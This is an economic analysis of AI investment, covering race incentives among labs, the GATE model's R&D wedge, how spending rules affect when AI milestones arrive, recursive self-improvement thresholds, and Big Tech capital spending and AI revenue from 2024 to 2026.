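### Harm that falls on outsiders

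Firms will also invest too much if other people bear part of the damage. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $100 billion from a project that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $50 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $500 billion, so a planner would refuse. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its owners' expected loss is at most $10 billion, and they go ahead.

Charles Jones's paper *The A.I. Dilemma* examines how much risk of human extinction a planner should accept in return for growth. The answer depends heavily on η, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. For example, suppose people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption, and AI brings either a tenfold rise in consumption or extinction. A planner would accept a risk of up to 28 per cent with η at 1, 19 per cent with GATE's η of 1.45, and 13 per cent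 with η at 2. GATE puts no value on survival and includes no extinction risk, so its planner never faces this choice.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a related conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. When society can learn about a technology's dangers over time, the best policy is gradual adoption, and firms that don't bear all the damage will adopt the technology at the wrong pace. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, whereas GATE's planner treats faster progress purely as a benefit.

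Even purely selfish firms have some reason to slow down if a disaster would ruin them too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to a maximum speed. Safety research advances at its own slower pace. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

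The following numbers simplify their model by keeping the risk constant. The discount rate is 15 per cent. A year of development at full speed raises a firm's profit by 30 per cent and lowers its rival's by 20 per cent, both measured in logarithms. Safety research advances at half the full speed of AI development, and the risk of disaster is 10 per cent a year whenever AI is ahead of safety research. The last column gives each firm's value as a multiple of its current yearly profit.

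| What the firms do | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep pace with safety research | 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) | 10 |
| Both race | 1 / (0.15 − 0.10 + 0.10) | 6.7 |
| One stops while its rival races | 1 / (0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10) | 2.2 for the firm that stops |

Both firms would do better if neither outpaced safety research. But a firm that stops alone loses business and still faces the danger its rival creates, so if each expects the other to race, both will race.

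Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone). At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. Firms can sustain pacing because each knows that if it pulls ahead, the other will chase it. Secrecy weakens this threat, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay, there is an equilibrium in which both race forever.

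Development costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so their results are about the speed of development and apply to spending only indirectly. They wrote after Amodei had called in September 2026 for developers to slow frontier development together, which several rival executives supported. His proposal would move the industry from the second row of the table to the first, which no company can do alone.

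Firms may race to build AGI (AI with general human-level ability) even when they expect it to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) identifies a critical market size above which they do so. Racing can make sense if losing is worse than winning. If a firm expects to lose $10 billion by reaching AGI first and $50 billion when a rival does, winning leaves it $40 billion better off than losing, even though it would prefer that nobody built AGI. In the paper's model, giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe, given that AGI arrives, changes sign at the critical market size.

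### What executives say about underinvesting

Executives' explanations for their spending are consistent with a race between firms, but also with other motives. On Alphabet's earnings call for the second quarter of 2024, an analyst asked whether the industry might have built too much capacity by the following year. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (*2024 Q2 Earnings Transcript*, 2024). Alphabet's capital expenditure was $13 billion that quarter and has since roughly quadrupled.

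An investor with such lopsided risks should build even when a boom is unlikely. If having too little capacity costs five times as much as having too much, building is the better choice whenever the chance of a boom is above one in six. Pichai didn't say how much more it would cost to have too little.

He gave two reasons. The first, which concerns rivals, was that failing to invest "to be at the front" had much more significant downsides. The second, which would also hold for a monopolist, was that Alphabet could use any surplus infrastructure elsewhere in its business and that it would last a long time. This second reason applies much less to a company that sells only AI, and GATE's 30 per cent depreciation rate for chips casts doubt on the long life. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, framed the decision more as a race, arguing that misspending a couple of hundred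 billion dollars would be unfortunate but that being late to superintelligence would be worse.

Chief executives have an obvious interest in describing heavy spending as prudent, so their statements deserve less weight than the pressure they face. The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, analysts were asking Pichai whether Google had ceded the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet was meanwhile raising its spending plans again. West (2026) testified to the United States Senate that the industry had turned to debt because of a concentrated market and a perceived race towards AGI. Amodei's complaint that some companies were taking too much risk shows that at least one competitor thought the race did not justify every risk.

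Race motives also make it harder to distinguish foresight from reinvested revenue. A company that copies its rivals' budgets may spend far ahead of its revenue without making its own forecast of full automation, so such spending is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

### What GATE's R&D wedge does

GATE's R&D wedge, written ξ (xi), allows for spillovers by shrinking research spending in the planner's equation:

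**expected growth of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending / ξ)^λ**

The public model lets users set ξ between 2 and 20, with a default of 8, and applies the same value to hardware and software research. The planner makes its plan once and never revises it, even though research turns out to be more productive than it expected.

The wedge is weak because ξ sits inside the power λ, so it multiplies the expected return on research by ξ^(−λ), or 0.72 when ξ is 10. (The paper's printed formulas for the return on an extra dollar leave out a factor of 1/ξ. Taken literally, they would make research look about seven times as rewarding, the opposite of what the text describes.)

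If an investor actually collected a tenth of the benefit of research, the investor's return on it would be multiplied by 0.1. ξ would have to be about 14 million to produce that effect. The table compares the two cases, holding constant the value of faster progress and the level of efficiency already reached.

| Index, no wedge = 100 | Expected return on research | Research spending | Actual efficiency growth |
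|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 10 in GATE | 72 | 69 | 95 |
| Investor collects a tenth of the benefit | 10 | 7 | 69 |

The wedge "barely changes" AI investment in 2025, as Potlogea and Ho put it, partly because it is weak and partly because it doesn't affect the return on chips. These two reasons may not fully explain so small a change, because if research took half of the planner's AI budget, cutting research by 31 per cent would lower the total by about 15 per cent.

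Either research takes a smaller share, or the planner moves the money into chips. Potlogea and Ho don't say which, but the second is plausible because a planner who expects slower progress has less reason to wait for cheaper hardware. Their result shows that GATE's 2025 figure holds under a mild discount on research, but not that spillovers are unimportant, because the test hardly includes them.

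Other differences between planner and market would need other adjustments. The table gives the likely direction of each.

| Difference from the planner's conditions | Research spending | Chip spending |
|---|---|---|
| Research spillovers | Lower | Little direct effect |
| Value passed on to customers | Lower | Lower |
| Monopoly | Lower or higher | Usually lower |
| Expected taxes or restrictions | Lower | Lower |
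| Taking rivals' customers | Higher | Higher |
| Races and pre-emption | Higher | Higher |
| Harm to outsiders | Higher | Higher |

*GATE* acknowledges that its planner framework leaves out strategic behaviour among AI firms, including competitive investment, market power and the timing of releases, so its estimates of the pace of AI progress may be wrong. The model therefore can't predict whether a dominant laboratory would hold back a new system. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, discussing the model in Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, note that a single representative agent makes all the big saving and investment decisions. With only one decision-maker, the model can't represent business stealing, in which one firm takes customers from another.

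Golub recommends adding more wedges, as taxes and subsidies on each kind of investment, and calls this an easy extension that could have large effects on timelines. He suggests that a winner-take-all market may work like a subsidy, because firms overinvest early to strengthen their claim to later monopoly profits. The existing wedge can't represent this, because a subsidy to research would need a ξ below 1 and the allowed range starts at 2.

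Even a large subsidy might have little effect on the number of new chips. Under GATE's formula for chip prices, a race that raised the world's yearly spending on chips from $133 billion to $200 billion would add only about 15 per cent to that number, because most of the extra money would go on the premium for fast expansion.

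## How far each rule moves the arrival date

A race, a subsidy or a far-sighted planner brings AI forward only by increasing purchases of effective compute. How many years this saves depends mostly on how fast chips and algorithms are improving anyway.

Suppose a milestone such as full automation requires developers to buy 10,000 times as much effective compute in a year as they buy today. Chips and algorithms together become four times as efficient every year, so g is 1.386 under every investment rule. The table compares six spending paths, all with this same rate of technical progress. The two paths where spending jumps represent foresight, because an investor who foresees the payoff can spend heavily at once. All the figures are illustrative.

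Each calculation divides the distance to cover, which is the natural logarithm of 10,000 (9.21), by the growth rate of effective compute. In the two revenue rows, that rate is g / (1 − b), as in the reinvestment loop.

| Spending path (illustration) | Calculation | Years to arrival | Yearly spending at arrival (today = 1) | Total spent (in years of today's budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 9.21 / 1.386 | 6.6 | 1 | 7 |
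| Preset path, growing 1.7-fold a year | 9.21 / (1.386 + 0.531) | 4.8 | 13 | 22 |
| Tenfold jump, then flat | (9.21 − 2.30) / 1.386 | 5.0 | 10 | 50 |
| Hundredfold jump, then flat | (9.21 − 4.61) / 1.386 | 3.3 | 100 | 332 |
| Reinvested revenue, b = 0.3 | 9.21 × 0.7 / 1.386 | 4.7 | 16 | 25 |
| Reinvested revenue, b = 0.5 | 9.21 × 0.5 / 1.386 | 3.3 | 100 | 71 |

The tenfold jump costs twice as much as either the preset path or the slower revenue loop but reaches the target later than both, so foresight doesn't always lead to earlier arrival. The jump raises the budget only once, while the other two rules keep raising it. The slower revenue loop passes ten times today's budget after 3.9 years and the preset path after 4.3, and each reaches the target within nine months of that.

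Under the revenue rule, effective compute reaches N times today's level at the same time as it would if the budget immediately jumped to N^b times today's. With N at 10,000, the equivalent jump is 16 times when b is 0.3 and 100 times when b is 0.5. If the target were only 100 times today's effective compute, the equivalent jump at b = 0.3 would be just four times, so the tenfold jump would reach the target well before the revenue rule. The more distant the target, the better compounding does relative to a jump.

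The hundredfold jump costs nearly five times as much as the faster revenue loop (last column), even though both give the same arrival date. Only the final year's purchases count towards the target, so the jump's earlier spending is wasted. An investor with perfect foresight would hold most of the money back until the end. GATE's planner has reasons to spend early that this arithmetic leaves out. It would pay a prohibitive premium if it bought all the chips at the last moment, and its research needs time to produce results.

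### What a larger budget is worth in years

On a flat budget, effective compute after T years is e^(gT) times today's. The milestone therefore arrives when e^(gT) = N, or T = ln(N) / g. If investors multiply the budget by m and hold it there, it arrives when m × e^(gT) = N, or T = [ln(N) − ln(m)] / g. Subtracting one from the other gives:

**years saved = ln(m) / g**

A given jump in spending saves the same amount of time however far away the target N is, as long as the jump doesn't overshoot it. Multiplying the budget by ten saves exactly the time chips and algorithms would have taken to become ten times as efficient.

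The next table repeats the illustration with efficiency doubling every year instead of quadrupling.

| Years to arrival | Efficiency ×4 a year | Efficiency ×2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Preset path, growing 1.7-fold a year | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Tenfold jump | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Hundredfold jump | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Reinvested revenue, b = 0.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Reinvested revenue, b = 0.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

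When technical progress is slower, a tenfold jump in investment brings the arrival date forward by 3.3 years instead of 1.7, because each year of waiting makes up for less investment.

Every wait doubles except the one on the preset path, where spending grows at the same pace regardless of technical progress. Under the revenue rule, slower progress means slower sales and smaller budgets. Arrival therefore comes almost two years earlier on the preset path than in the slower revenue loop. By then, however, the preset path's yearly budget is 54 times today's, and the rule doesn't model whether anyone would agree to pay that.

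An error in the compute threshold for full automation moves the arrival date as much as a proportional change in the budget. If full automation needs ten times more effective compute than a forecaster assumed, the extra wait on a flat budget cancels the gain from a tenfold increase in spending. GATE's range for the threshold spans eight orders of magnitude, a difference of 13 years even when efficiency quadruples annually. No budget could make up for that, because AI capital already takes almost 1 per cent of world output and a hundredfold increase would take nearly all of it.

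The formula also assumes that m times the money buys m times the chips. GATE includes a premium for fast expansion, so sixty times the money buys only three and a half times the chips. At GATE's initial rate of efficiency growth, this brings the arrival date forward by 1.3 years instead of 4.2.

### Construction time and a limit on money

Two more changes make the illustration more realistic. First, extra compute arrives two years after someone decides to pay for it, and no project larger than today's is already under construction. Second, nobody will fund a yearly budget above ten times today's. This limit is a guess, though it is close to Davidson's ceiling of 10 per cent of GWP if today's spending is about 1 per cent. Efficiency still quadruples every year.

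| Years to arrival | No limits | Two-year delay | Tenfold ceiling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Preset path, growing 1.7-fold a year | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Tenfold jump | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Hundredfold jump | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Reinvested revenue, b = 0.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Reinvested revenue, b = 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The construction delay doesn't affect the jumps, because the extra chips still arrive before the target date. It slows the paths on which spending grows, because every increase takes effect two years late. The revenue loops slow the most, because late compute also delays revenue. With the delay, the tenfold jump overtakes the preset path and the slower revenue loop, so foresight is most useful when building takes a long time.

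A long enough delay affects jumps too. If a hundredfold expansion needed new chip plants and took 4.5 years, the milestone would arrive in 4.5 years instead of 3.3. Such a delay is plausible if, as Epoch AI estimates, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times.

With a budget ceiling, all paths that hit the ceiling before reaching the target arrive on the same date, so the investment rule affects only how much people spend on the way. If the ceiling were three times today's budget, all five rising paths would take 5.9 years. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that funding will reach its limit by about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

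With both limits in place, the five rising paths arrive within half a year of each other. If efficiency only doubled each year, they would arrive closer together, between 10.0 and 10.2 years from now, because all would have time to reach or nearly reach the ceiling. The choice of rule matters most when investment can grow a hundredfold and factories can expand fast enough to match it.

### What GATE's add-ons change

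With all three of GATE's add-ons turned on (the R&D wedge, investor uncertainty and workers who can't change tasks), the economy grows by 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive only around full automation. In the default run, growth can pass 20 per cent a year with fewer tasks automated. Potlogea and Ho compare the two runs by level of automation rather than by year. They show that growth is lower at a given level of automation with the add-ons on, but the add-ons could delay reaching that level by almost nothing or by many years.

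The formula for years saved suggests that the add-ons affect growth more than they affect the arrival date. Uncertainty and the wedge cut the first year's AI budget by three-eighths. At GATE's rate of efficiency growth, losing three-eighths of the chips would delay arrival by half a year. But fast expansion carries a premium in GATE, so the smaller budget buys only about an eighth fewer chips, which delays arrival by less than two months.

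Slower growth reduces later budgets. An economy that grows by 12 per cent a year instead of 22 per cent is 23 per cent smaller after three years. If AI investment is a fixed share of output, this delays arrival by about three months. These delays could accumulate over a long transition, and the wedge also slows research a little, so the total might exceed a year. That would still be small compared with the uncertainty about the technology.

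*GATE* supports this reading. It says uncertainty can delay investment, but names the "FLOP gap" as the main influence on the speed of automation. This gap is the difference in compute between the training run that automates the first new tasks and the one that automates the last, and it is six orders of magnitude by default. Widening it by one order of magnitude would add 2.4 years on a flat budget, several times the effect of the smaller first-year budget.

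### If algorithms need growing budgets too

The illustration assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace regardless of spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so algorithms improve faster only if the computing power for experiments grows faster.

Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system can complete, usually with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates. Whitfill and colleagues show that, in their model, this makes the horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

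A flat budget delays arrival far more if algorithmic progress depends on research inputs. By one estimate, algorithms improve by about 0.95 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in those inputs. Suppose spending is flat and research inputs grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, which is 0.275 a year in GATE. Algorithms then improve by 0.26 a year, and a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute takes 17 years. If algorithms instead kept improving at GATE's starting rate of 0.70 a year, it would take about nine and a half years.

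Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same while the training compute varies. The model predicts that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 91 per cent of the variation within families across 30 data points, and for 95 per cent after a correction for how efficiently each language model had used its training compute. The fit is good, but it comes from only two families, the line flattens somewhat at the top, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

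Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which stay near the past trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the trend implies. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to come after the slowdown. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

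Including human researchers softens the result only a little. If their number keeps growing at its usual rate while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50. In METR's original paper on horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the expected effect is milder, with compute limits slowing progress "somewhat" and developers partly compensating by investing more in algorithms. The paper also notes that long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling rate than on a constant factor. A growing budget affects the doubling rate, so it changes these forecasts much more than a single jump does.

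### Whether progress must speed up or slow down

Benjamin Todd argues in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* that AI progress will either accelerate or slow markedly between about 2028 and 2032, because computing power and the number of researchers cannot keep growing as fast as they are now. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours first published the article in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026.

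Todd worries more about a shortage of chips than a shortage of money. Another hundredfold increase in training compute would cost trillions of dollars, but on current trends AI revenue could reach trillions within one to three years. AI chips already take up about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so after one more doubling their growth will depend on new plants. Those plants need lithography machines from ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced kind. Todd thinks ASML's limits might hold growth in chip production to 20 per cent a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, computing power would then grow by about 50 per cent a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently.

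By his estimate, progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing quickly. His figures for recent progress support this estimate. They put annual growth at fourfold for training compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency, or 144-fold combined over two years. If compute grew by 56 per cent a year (1.2 × 1.3) and algorithms still improved threefold, the same progress would take 3.2 years. If algorithms slowed in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it would take 6.2 years.

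Todd also reports that time horizons for coding and similar tasks now double every four months, down from seven before 2024. That makes the specific dates in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast less reliable. If the trend is faster, AI reaches more milestones before compute growth slows, so the slowdown causes shorter delays.

He gives about 40 per cent to transformative AI within the next few years, 30 per cent to a slower arrival before 2036, and 30 per cent to everything else, and says these numbers can easily move by 25 points from day to day. His claim that inputs can't keep growing at this rate is much stronger than his claim that slower inputs must lead to either acceleration or a marked slowdown. A production limit works like the ceiling in the illustration and slows input growth under every investment rule. But growth can also settle at a steady rate, as it does in a revenue loop with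 b below 1. Progress can accelerate while inputs slow only if some feedback loop is strong enough to keep speeding itself up, and the most likely candidate is AI that does AI research.

### When AI improves its own software

If AI systems could find better algorithms by themselves, progress would need less new capital. If this raised efficiency growth on the existing stock of chips from fourfold to 16-fold a year, a tenfold jump in spending would save ten months instead of 20. GATE can't represent a fast version of this. Potlogea and Ho explain that its whole economy would have to grow at a rate such as 1,000 per cent for software efficiency to rise by several orders of magnitude in a year.

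Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong such a loop must be. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. In their main calculation, this happens when:

**return to research × research gained from abler AI × ability gained from better algorithms > 1**

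The first factor is about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which AI gains about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of effective compute. The middle factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

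Anthropic's best public models rose by 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading that gain evenly over the 16 points, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has really risen by about 9 per cent per point. That puts the strength of the loop at 0.56, well short of 1. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

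The result is fragile, as the next table shows. It changes one input at a time, using alternatives that Cunningham and colleagues list themselves.

| Input | Strength of the software loop |
|---|---|
| Central values | 0.56 |
| AI makes engineers twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.2 |

The average also hides any recent change. If the engineers' productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, each of those points would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, and if algorithms aren't keeping pace, the return to research is below 1. The evidence is consistent with a strengthening loop but doesn't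 show how close it is to the threshold. The pace of progress may not settle this either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), another model of the loop, finds that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification.

Money can strengthen the loop. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include revenue, which pays for chips that train better models and run more experiments. The strengths of the different loops add up. A simplified version leaves out data and assumes that compute makes up two-thirds of research costs, in line with an estimate they cite that salaries are about a third. The condition then becomes:

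**software loop + b × (1 + 2/3) > 1**

Here b is the revenue elasticity from the reinvestment rule. With a software loop of 0.56, the loop and reinvested revenue together pass the threshold for sustained acceleration if b exceeds 0.26. With a software loop of 0.28, b must exceed 0.43. Both values of b are plausible for the AI industry. Reinvested revenue could therefore sustain acceleration when the software loop is too weak to do so alone, and the investment rule would then matter a great deal just before the threshold.

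This calculation is crude because it assumes that developers can buy more chips without driving up chip prices and ignores the years between earning revenue and running new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and they leave measuring the combined condition to later work.

Capital could also remain important after AI takes over much of the research. Suppose a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double, which is worth half a year in the fourfold illustration. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. A loop could speed up progress on narrow abilities without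 improving broad ones much, and full automation would still need better data or new methods.

Algorithms may also need large training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has mostly helped such runs. They describe an extreme version in which a better algorithm adds nothing until the training run is big enough to exploit it. AI researchers could then produce improvements faster than anyone could use them, and ability would stop rising until investors paid for a larger run.

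## What was spent and earned from 2024 to 2026

Company accounts are a good record of what investors have paid for computing power so far, because a few American firms buy most of it. Wachter and Wachter compiled the five largest firms' capital expenditure from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

| Capital expenditure ($ billions) | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Change on the year before |
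|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | −3% |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | +51% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | +69% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | +98% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | +44% |

The 2026 row mostly uses forecasts that the companies gave in the first half of that year. None had given formal figures for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 row from signed contracts, leases and recent growth.

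The 2026 total equals about 2.4 per cent of American GDP. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent in the late 1990s. (The comparison is approximate, because the companies spend some of this money abroad.)

The table leaves out Chinese companies, xAI and four specialist cloud companies, including CoreWeave. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and the four cloud companies spent another $17 billion in 2024 and about $40 billion in 2025, and will spend about $95 billion in 2026.

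### Fiscal years, leases and satellites

Spending nearly doubled in 2026, but the table makes it look like a full doubling. For Microsoft and Oracle, the rows up to 2025 use financial years, which end in June and May respectively, while the 2026 row uses the calendar year, or close to it. The increase from 2025 to 2026 therefore includes about a year and a half of growth at these two companies.

According to the quarterly figures that Wachter and Wachter quote, Microsoft spent about $83 billion in calendar 2025, not $65 billion, and Oracle spent about $34 billion, not $21 billion. These corrections raise the 2025 total to about $412 billion and lower the 2026 growth rate from 98 to 83 per cent.

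A company that rents a data centre may report much less capital expenditure than one that builds the same data centre. By March 2026, Microsoft had signed $197 billion of leases that had not yet started, more than twice as much as nine months earlier. Some of Oracle's customers buy their own chips and install them in Oracle's buildings. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the equipment in those buildings could reach 1.3 to 2 times what Oracle's reported spending implies.

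Companies also define capital expenditure differently, which makes forecasts hard to check. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, but its reported spending for the first three quarters adds up to about $178 billion. That would leave only about $42 billion for the fourth quarter, an unlikely drop from $79 billion in the third. The forecast and the reported total probably aren't comparable, because the forecast covers only cash spending and the third-quarter figure includes finance leases.

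Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon's plans for 2026 include robots and satellites, and its cloud business, AWS, accounted for about 65 per cent of its third-quarter spending. A crude correction is to subtract the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022, before the boom, which leaves $226 billion for 2025 and $600 billion for 2026. This correction removes too much if the companies were already buying AI chips in 2022, and too little if their other investment has grown since.

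The flat total for 2023 probably hides a large shift of this kind. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold that year. Some of the five must have cut other investment to pay for chips, as Amazon may have done when its total fell by $11 billion. AI spending therefore took off about a year before total spending did.

Some of the AI spending is for uses other than chatbots and coding agents. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and according to outside estimates, this work took up about half of its AI computing power in mid-2025. Epoch AI thinks the five best-equipped frontier developers together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

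### The third quarter of 2026 and plans for 2027

Charles Fitzgerald, who tracks capital spending on his blog Platformonomics, counts only Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. His *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts their combined spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and at over $515 billion in the first nine months of the year.

| Guidance for 2026 ($ billions) | January | July | October |
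|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

If Oracle spends the $65 billion in Wachter and Wachter's table, the five-company total for 2026 is about $795 billion. That is $40 billion above their forecast and 93 per cent above the corrected figure for 2025.

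The companies have given only general indications of their spending for 2027. Amazon, for example, expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars unless the industry agrees to slow down. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for the same four is close to that, at $985 billion.

### What AI earned

The best evidence on AI revenue comes from the accounts Anthropic had to publish before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and an amendment a week later added third-quarter figures. Auditors must check the annual figures in an American prospectus, but not the quarterly ones.

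| Anthropic ($ billions) | 2024 | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.39 | 4.59 | 33.24 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 2.4 | 7.33 | 18.81 |
| Compute spending per dollar of revenue | 6.3 | 1.6 | 0.57 |

The annual revenue figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives the compute bill for 2025 and puts it at three times the 2024 bill. The nine-month figures come from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

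These accounts also show how much a run rate can overstate a growing company's annual revenue. Audited revenue was $41 million in 2023, and in each year from 2023 to 2025 it was about half the figure Amodei had given, or less. The more recent run rate matches revenue more closely. Anthropic reported a run rate of over $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, which comes to about $68 billion a year.

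*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose by 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, after rising by 144 per cent the quarter before. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have risen by about 52 per cent, so price competition explains only a little of the slowdown.

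OpenAI has not published accounts. Its revenue run rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. A run rate from the middle of a year is a reasonable estimate of that year's revenue, but it is the company's own claim.

The big cloud companies also earn revenue from AI, but they don't report all of it separately. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to The Business Times. That total includes ordinary storage and software as well as sales of Google's own AI chips. Microsoft said its AI business had reached an annual revenue rate of $37 billion in March 2026, up 123 per cent in a year.

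### Counting each dollar once

Adding the developers' revenue to the cloud companies' would count some of this money twice. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude, and Anthropic passes $55 of it to Amazon for computing power. Anthropic reports revenue of $100 and Amazon reports $55, but customers outside the industry have paid only $100.

Anthropic also receives money from the cloud companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through Google, Amazon or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic includes these fees in its revenue and records them as a cost.

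When Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the cost of the chips appears in Amazon's capital expenditure and again, through the rent, in Anthropic's compute bill. The spending total should therefore exclude developers' compute bills, and capital expenditure should be compared with what final customers pay.

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $18 billion in 2025. Their 2026 total is about $90 billion if Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third. These totals leave out what Google, Microsoft and others earn from AI directly. Adding all $37 billion of Microsoft's AI revenue, some of which comes from OpenAI, would raise the 2026 total to about $127 billion.

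### How the rules did

The table sets each rule's prediction beside the five companies' spending. It uses Wachter and Wachter's totals, without the correction for fiscal years.

| Rule | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight (GATE's default) | 24% of GWP in 2025 | 0.35% | about 70 times too high |
| GATE with uncertainty and the R&D wedge | 15% of GWP in 2025 | 0.35% | about 43 times too high |
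| Strict revenue rule | at most $18 billion in 2025 | $381 billion, or $226 billion above the 2022 level | 13 to 21 times too low |
| Constant ratio of spending to revenue, starting in 2025 | $1,950 billion in 2026 | $755 billion | 2.6 times too high |
| Flat trend from 2022–23 | $150 billion in 2026 | $755 billion | 5 times too low |
| 70% yearly growth, starting in 2025 | $648 billion in 2026 | $755 billion | 14% too low |

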